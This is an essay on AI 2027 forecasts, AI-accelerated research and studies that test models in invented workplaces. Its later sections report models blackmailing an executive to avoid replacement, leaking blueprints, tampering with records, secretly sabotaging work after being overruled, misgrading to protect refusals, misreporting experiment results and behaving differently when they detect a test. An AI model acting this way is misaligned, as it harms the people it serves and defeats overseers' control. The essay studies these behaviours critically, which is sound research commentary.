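The main reason for the change was the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought it was doubling every five and a half months and now put the figure at four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon a model would need to reach the milestone from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this second revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. It is a judgement about how hard the milestone is to reach, and nobody can check it until a model gets there.

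In their next update, the team estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. They conceded that China had not merged its AI projects, and that the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain by mid-2026. They also said that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. This makes a background condition explicit, so someone who expects regulation to delay AI can accept the forecast and still expect a later date.

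FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own, more cautious forecasts to the original project. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written in April, one of its forecasters finds an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, training a model to code also makes it a good hacker, and the company keeps a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave the model to only about 40 organisations.

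Some of the other parallels are loose. In the scenario, officials push individual employees who sympathise with AI safety out of the leading company. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over its limits on military use of its models. A reader who looks for resemblances after the event will usually find some, and FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score. FutureSearch moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031, and that small change is probably a better guide to how much weight the parallels deserve.

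### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The multiplier matters more than any of these details, and the best evidence about it comes from inside Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a main estimate of 1.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

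The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

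METR estimated the speed of progress as a whole, while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. We can roughly convert one into the other using the scenario's assumption that algorithms and computing power contribute equally. If progress is *r* times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the multiplier is 1 + 1.6(*r* − 1).

| Estimate of overall speed | Implied multiplier | When the scenario reaches it |
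|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.2 | Before 2026 |
| 1.4 (including other companies) | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 | Around the end of 2026 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 4.0 | March 2027 |

METR's main estimate puts Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule, though its lowest estimate would leave Anthropic at least a year behind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more definite and considers reality several months ahead of the scenario. He could be right, since METR's figure is an average over a year in which progress may have been speeding up, but the public evidence is too imprecise to show that he is.

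Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their work is only one ingredient of better algorithms. In a simple economic model where work and computing power matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research goes on, which was also Thorstad's reason for expecting AI progress to slow down.

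Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The result also depends on how the two ingredients are weighted. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as computing power, the four-to-ninefold increase would shrink to roughly three-to-fivefold. Cotra herself says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

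Cotra adds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it might soon meet its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same week, calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models were past the company's early warning threshold.

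The research group Epoch AI got less dramatic results when it tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of AI chip time each. For comparison, it used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

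Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and seems to have copied older techniques. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then reported the results misleadingly. Two newer models did not fully match the human method, although they had probably seen it in their training data.

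These results are compatible with METR's, because a company can go twice as fast with AI that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the ideas and check the results. The scenario's own Agent-3 still relies on people for some of this in the spring of 2027. But Epoch AI's test counts against the idea that publicly available models could take over the whole job by October 2026, though the test covered only one invention and Anthropic's internal models may be better. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that its progress has been "exceptionally fast".

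### Two kinds of known limit

A critic who says that AI research going fifty times faster is beyond known limits could mean that a physical law forbids it, or only that nobody has done it yet. Limits of the second kind are records, which can be broken quickly. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the record a year from now will be eight times today's.

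The conservation of energy is a limit of the first kind, and no amount of effort could overturn it. If an inventor says that next year's machine will put out more energy than it takes in, we can reject the claim without asking how clever the inventor is or how much money the project has. We might be wrong about the law, but a run of good engineering results would be no reason to think so.

Computer chips are subject to both kinds of limit. Engineers may beat the current record for chip efficiency next year, but they can't get below Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

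Better chips could beat the current record for energy efficiency, so a critic would be mistaken to treat that record as a physical limit. But a scenario that assumed chips would erase bits with less energy than Landauer's limit by 2030 would be wrong however good the engineers were.

So critics who call a capability impossible need to say what would stop it. Owen and Bye's results support the claim that some recent models could not invent a good training method unaided, but not that AI never will. A regulator who relied on these results would have to reassess every few months. A shortage that cleverer models can't easily make up for, such as a lack of chips for experiments, would be a better reason for doubt, though it might only cause a delay.

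Anyone who assumes that a capability will exist by a particular date has to show that the work can be finished in time, as well as that no physical law forbids it. No physical law forbids a crewed landing on Mars next year, but there isn't enough time to prepare one. The mathematical results are only limited help here, because a computer can check a proof without building anything, whereas a new training method needs thousands of hours of experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for forecasts that depend on METR's time horizons.

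### What a scientific barrier would have to be like

Some people expect AI to stall before it becomes dangerous. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work out what would have to be true for this to save us. They call it a technical plateau, in which the science is too difficult for anyone ever to build an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. It is one of four ways they think humanity could survive. The others are a worldwide ban (a "cultural plateau"), powerful AI whose goals don't lead it to destroy us, and reliable ways of detecting and disabling AI whose goals do.

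The barrier would have to be strong enough to rule out both a system that terrorists could use to destroy humanity and one that acted by itself. It would also have to last, since Cappelen and his co-authors are asking whether humanity survives for thousands of years. They consider the objections that today's language models will never learn to plan and that developers will run out of human-written data. Both might be right about the next few decades but wrong about the next few millennia.

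Showing that superintelligence is impossible would not be enough either. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have far more of than we do, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could also be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry. The barrier would therefore have to keep AI below human level, even though evolution has already produced human-level intelligence.

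A moderate belief in such a plateau doesn't reduce the risk much. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that all three of the other ways of surviving would fail if AI became extremely powerful. Someone who gives the plateau a 10 per cent chance should put the risk at 18 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent lowers the risk only to 10 per cent. They would have to be 99 per cent sure of the plateau to lower the risk to 0.2 per cent through this belief alone.

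*AI 2027* could fail as a forecast because of a much weaker obstacle than a technical plateau lasting thousands of years. A chip shortage that delayed research until 2035 would make all its dates wrong. But even completely refuting the plateau would give no reason to expect superintelligence in December 2027 or any other particular year.

The distinction between a scientific barrier and a choice can also be unclear. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that science needs money, talent and favourable norms, so research could stall because nobody would fund it. A government that hopes for this kind of barrier can help create it, but it can only wait to find out whether a scientific one exists.

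### Wrong dates and a possible mechanism

AI 2027 shows a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, though most of its authors expected that milestone later. If the month passes without one, the forecast of that date will have failed, and many people will say that the whole scenario has too. The scenario would still describe a mechanism in which AI speeds up AI research until people can no longer follow or correct what it does. Whether readers can use the mechanism without the dates depends on the decision they are making.

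In AI 2027, a few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do, and almost nobody else outside the company does. The case for requiring AI companies to tell the government about powerful models they use only internally would be about as good if Agent-2 arrived in 2029. The same is true of protecting models against theft, which takes years to get right and which the companies say they want anyway.

Other decisions depend on how quickly the later steps follow one another. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. At 65 per cent of that speed it would take 14 months, and at a fifth of the speed, which Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered plausible, nearly four years. A legislature that waited for the superhuman coder and then needed two years to pass a law and put it into effect would be too late in the first two cases but have time to spare in the third.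 It can't learn which case to expect by grading the predictions for 2025, because the stage after the superhuman coder had not begun. It can still use the nine-month version as a stress test, as the port did with a high sea level, without treating it as the expected future.

If defenders of the scenario keep its mechanism and explain every missed prediction as slightly slower progress, nothing could ever count against it. They could avoid this by saying in advance what would. For example, if AI took over nearly all the coding at the leading companies and their models still improved at the old rate two years later, that would be strong evidence against the central assumption. METR's study was a test of this kind, and its result favours the scenario. Outsiders could judge the result better if they could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

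The darker ending of AI 2027 also requires Agent-4 to have goals of its own and to deceive the people who test it. Even if measurements of research speed showed a higher multiplier, they couldn't show whether a real model would do that.

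## Tests that place AI models in invented workplaces

Researchers test whether real models would turn against the people in charge, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, by writing a fictional workplace, giving a model a job in it and recording what it does. The model's own output continues the story, so nobody has to guess what it would do in that scenario. But an author still invents the background, and the result may depend on it as heavily as our verdicts about people who split in two depend on the background of those scenarios.

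### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The best-known test of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares the new priorities, and that Johnson is having an affair. The model has no instructions to blackmail Johnson, but it could use the affair to do so.

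In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer desktop, found the emails and sent Johnson a veiled threat. Anthropic then gave similar material as text to 16 models from several developers, running each model a hundred times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. A small addition to Llama 4 Maverick's prompt raised its rate from zero to 12 per cent.

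Wilkes wanted thought experimenters to change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Anthropic could do this by editing the emails, and got these results for two of the models.

| What the model reads | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal conflicts with the company's, and it faces replacement | 96% | 80% |
| It faces replacement by a system with the same goals | 86% | 0% |
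| Neither | 0% | 0% |

In a companion story, a model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival. Every model did so at least sometimes when its goal conflicted with the company's, even though the emails guaranteed that it would keep its job. When a model faced neither a conflict nor a threat to its job, only Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints, and only once. So in these stories the conflict or the threat caused the misconduct. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate only from 96 to 37 per cent.

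### What the set-up takes for granted

The story assumes particular deployment conditions (the access, permissions, supervision and infrastructure that a system has in use). It also assumes that the model has no good alternative and that the clues are hard to miss. All of this was possible in 2025, since the first demonstration ran on an ordinary desktop. The table gives rough judgements of how common each condition was and is.

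| Condition | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to email, with the power to send it | Rare | Common among personal agents, probably still rare for a whole company's email |
| No human review before the agent acts | Rare for actions that matter | More common, especially among personal agents |
| Blackmail as the only way to avoid replacement | Rare | Rare |
| All the important clues close together | Rare | Rare |

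When the study appeared, most people still used AI through chat windows. By July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues could cite OpenClaw, software that gives an agent broad permissions and tools for personal use, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They also describe a real incident in which an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, even though nobody had set up the situation to leave it no other option.

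The forced choice took more work to set up. Anthropic implied that colleagues had already failed to persuade Johnson, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. In a real office, an agent can usually write to somebody else, and Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical methods when any were available. It also concedes that the short set of emails may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A real agent might never notice the affair among thousands of messages about invoices and meetings.

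Companies control only some of these conditions. They can't guarantee that an agent will never face a dilemma, but they can limit what it reads and require a person to approve anything irreversible, as Anthropic recommends. If the harm in a scenario depends on nobody checking outgoing email, checking it is a safeguard, even if the rest of the scenario is unlikely.

### The chimpanzee who seemed to sign

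In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such tests to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace worked with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who at first seemed to be learning to sign. After watching hours of recordings, Terrace realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think that researchers can similarly prompt an AI by writing a story that invites misconduct.

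They argue that the blackmail study therefore provides little evidence about how inclined models are to blackmail people, or how often it would happen in ordinary use, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle at home. They also think a menacing plot can make dull behaviour look sinister. If we tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

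Some of their other complaints, about anecdotes and missing control conditions, apply better to other studies than to this one, but the comparison with an actor has held up well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the blackmail for Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. This explanation is reassuring only while the model's tools are simulated, because an agent with a working email account can send a real threat while playing a part.

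### One occurrence and how often

Researchers often reply that they only want to show that something can happen. Summerfield and colleagues quote an earlier study in which an AI traded on inside information and then hid what it had done. That study drew no conclusions about likelihood and called its example an "existence proof". Anthropic likewise said that it had shown that blackmail was possible, and that it knew of no real case.

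Evidence that something happens at least once (an existence claim) may not show how often it happens (a frequency claim). If a manufacturer says that its nail gun can't fire when dropped, an engineer can refute the claim by dropping it at fifty angles and finding one at which it fires, even if carpenters hardly ever drop a nail gun at that angle. But she can't use that result to tell an insurer how many accidents to expect, because she was looking for the angles most likely to cause one. Anthropic searched in much the same way, by rewriting its prompts until two of its own models misbehaved more often.

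To estimate how often models would attempt blackmail, we also need to know how often the situation arises. Suppose that AI agents do a billion jobs a year and that one job in a million resembles Summit Bridge. A model with a 96 per cent blackmail rate would make 960 attempts, and one with an 80 per cent rate would make 800. If only one job in a billion resembles it, we should expect about one attempt from either model. Changing the assumed share of such jobs, which is unknown, changes the estimate a thousandfold, far more than switching models does. The study also doesn't measure blackmail in situations unlike the one it tested.

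An artificial background can support an existence claim, but only if it doesn't dictate the result. If the prompt had ordered the model to blackmail Johnson, a threat would have shown only that the model follows orders. The background must also fit the claim. The study refutes the claim that safety training reliably stops these models from blackmailing anyone. It does not show that AI agents blackmail people in real offices, which would require the situation to occur in one. In the terms James Wilson borrowed for thought experiments, the control conditions support the study's internal validity, but its external validity remains open.

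Summerfield and colleagues object that a single occurrence may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and we have to see whether it happens again. Ninety-six threats in a hundred runs can't be a fluke, but they all come from one story, and the model may not blackmail people in others.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), also from the AI Security Institute, responded to this criticism by testing many scenarios. The researchers varied 12 background factors across 11 settings and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. When giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had a large effect, it almost always increased misconduct. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which is odd if the models were calculating how to achieve their goals.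 But the clues about whether it would work were subtle, so the models may have missed them.

Their work also shows how control conditions can mislead. If researchers choose a story because it produced unusually many threats, almost any change to it may reduce the number, since an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers could then mistake the drop for the effect of removing the threat of replacement. To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models. They still had to adjust the settings to get enough misconduct to study, so they don't know how well their findings carry over to more natural settings.

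### Newer models and new stories

Anthropic has largely eliminated the original behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of agentic misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero on blackmail after training on situations similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those. In experiments on an older model, training on more general examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, was as effective as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the test.

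A test can also become unreliable once its scenario is famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and blueprint stories with models from several companies and found no successful blackmail or espionage. It recommends harder and less public scenarios. Repeated refusals in one famous story are weak evidence that a model would refuse in every other story.

Lynch and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in which the model can simply refuse. In one, a founder who is closing his business asks an agent to tidy up the company's files, including a record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another story, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the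 other eleven models never did.

These numbers show that the behaviour recurs, but they can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues refined each story against particular models, so the others might do worse in stories tailored to them. The sample is also small, so a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

They also asked models to grade whether another AI had obeyed its instructions, when it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. In one version, the models read that the correct grade would be used to train such refusals out of future models. In the other, they read that the incorrect grade would be used that way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade in 74 per cent of trials with the first version and 3 per cent with the second. The versions differed by only one sentence, so the expected consequences of the grade must have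 influenced which grade the model gave.

### Replaying real conversations

Ordinary use is a better starting point for estimating frequencies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

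Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in seven. The worst forecast was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

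Replaying old conversations can't replace testing in invented workplaces. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show what happens when people start giving agents new powers, such as control of a company's email. OpenAI therefore considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, and replayed conversations better for problems likely to occur in normal use.

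### Can the model tell?

Another reason Williams and colleagues used real conversations is that models often recognise tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from each set of traditional tests, but only about 5 per cent of real or replayed conversations. It seems to have recognised many of the tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

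*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a similar task. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Summerfield and colleagues warn that sorting other people's transcripts is not the same as recognising one's own situation, much as a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting where its own computer is.

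It is harder to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one version of the blackmail story, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said that it was in a test 64.8 per cent of the time and that the situation was real 21.4 per cent. It used blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called tests and 55.1 per cent of those it called real. Anthropic infers that its study may understate how badly models would behave in real deployments.

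That is possible, but the model sorted these runs itself, so this was not a controlled comparison. A run already heading towards blackmail might be more likely to include the statement that everything is real. The notice also lowered the blackmail rate. Even if every run in which the model took no position had ended in blackmail, the rate would have been 30 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent without the notice.

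Researchers have since got better evidence by intervening directly. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it recognised a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on other models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on their answers. The effect probably varies between models and tests, which makes it hard to correct for. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

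Models can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

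Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not show how likely a model is to do this, because very few of those transcripts can have combined a hacking task with an accidental internet connection. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped if it had been real. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed about their surroundings.
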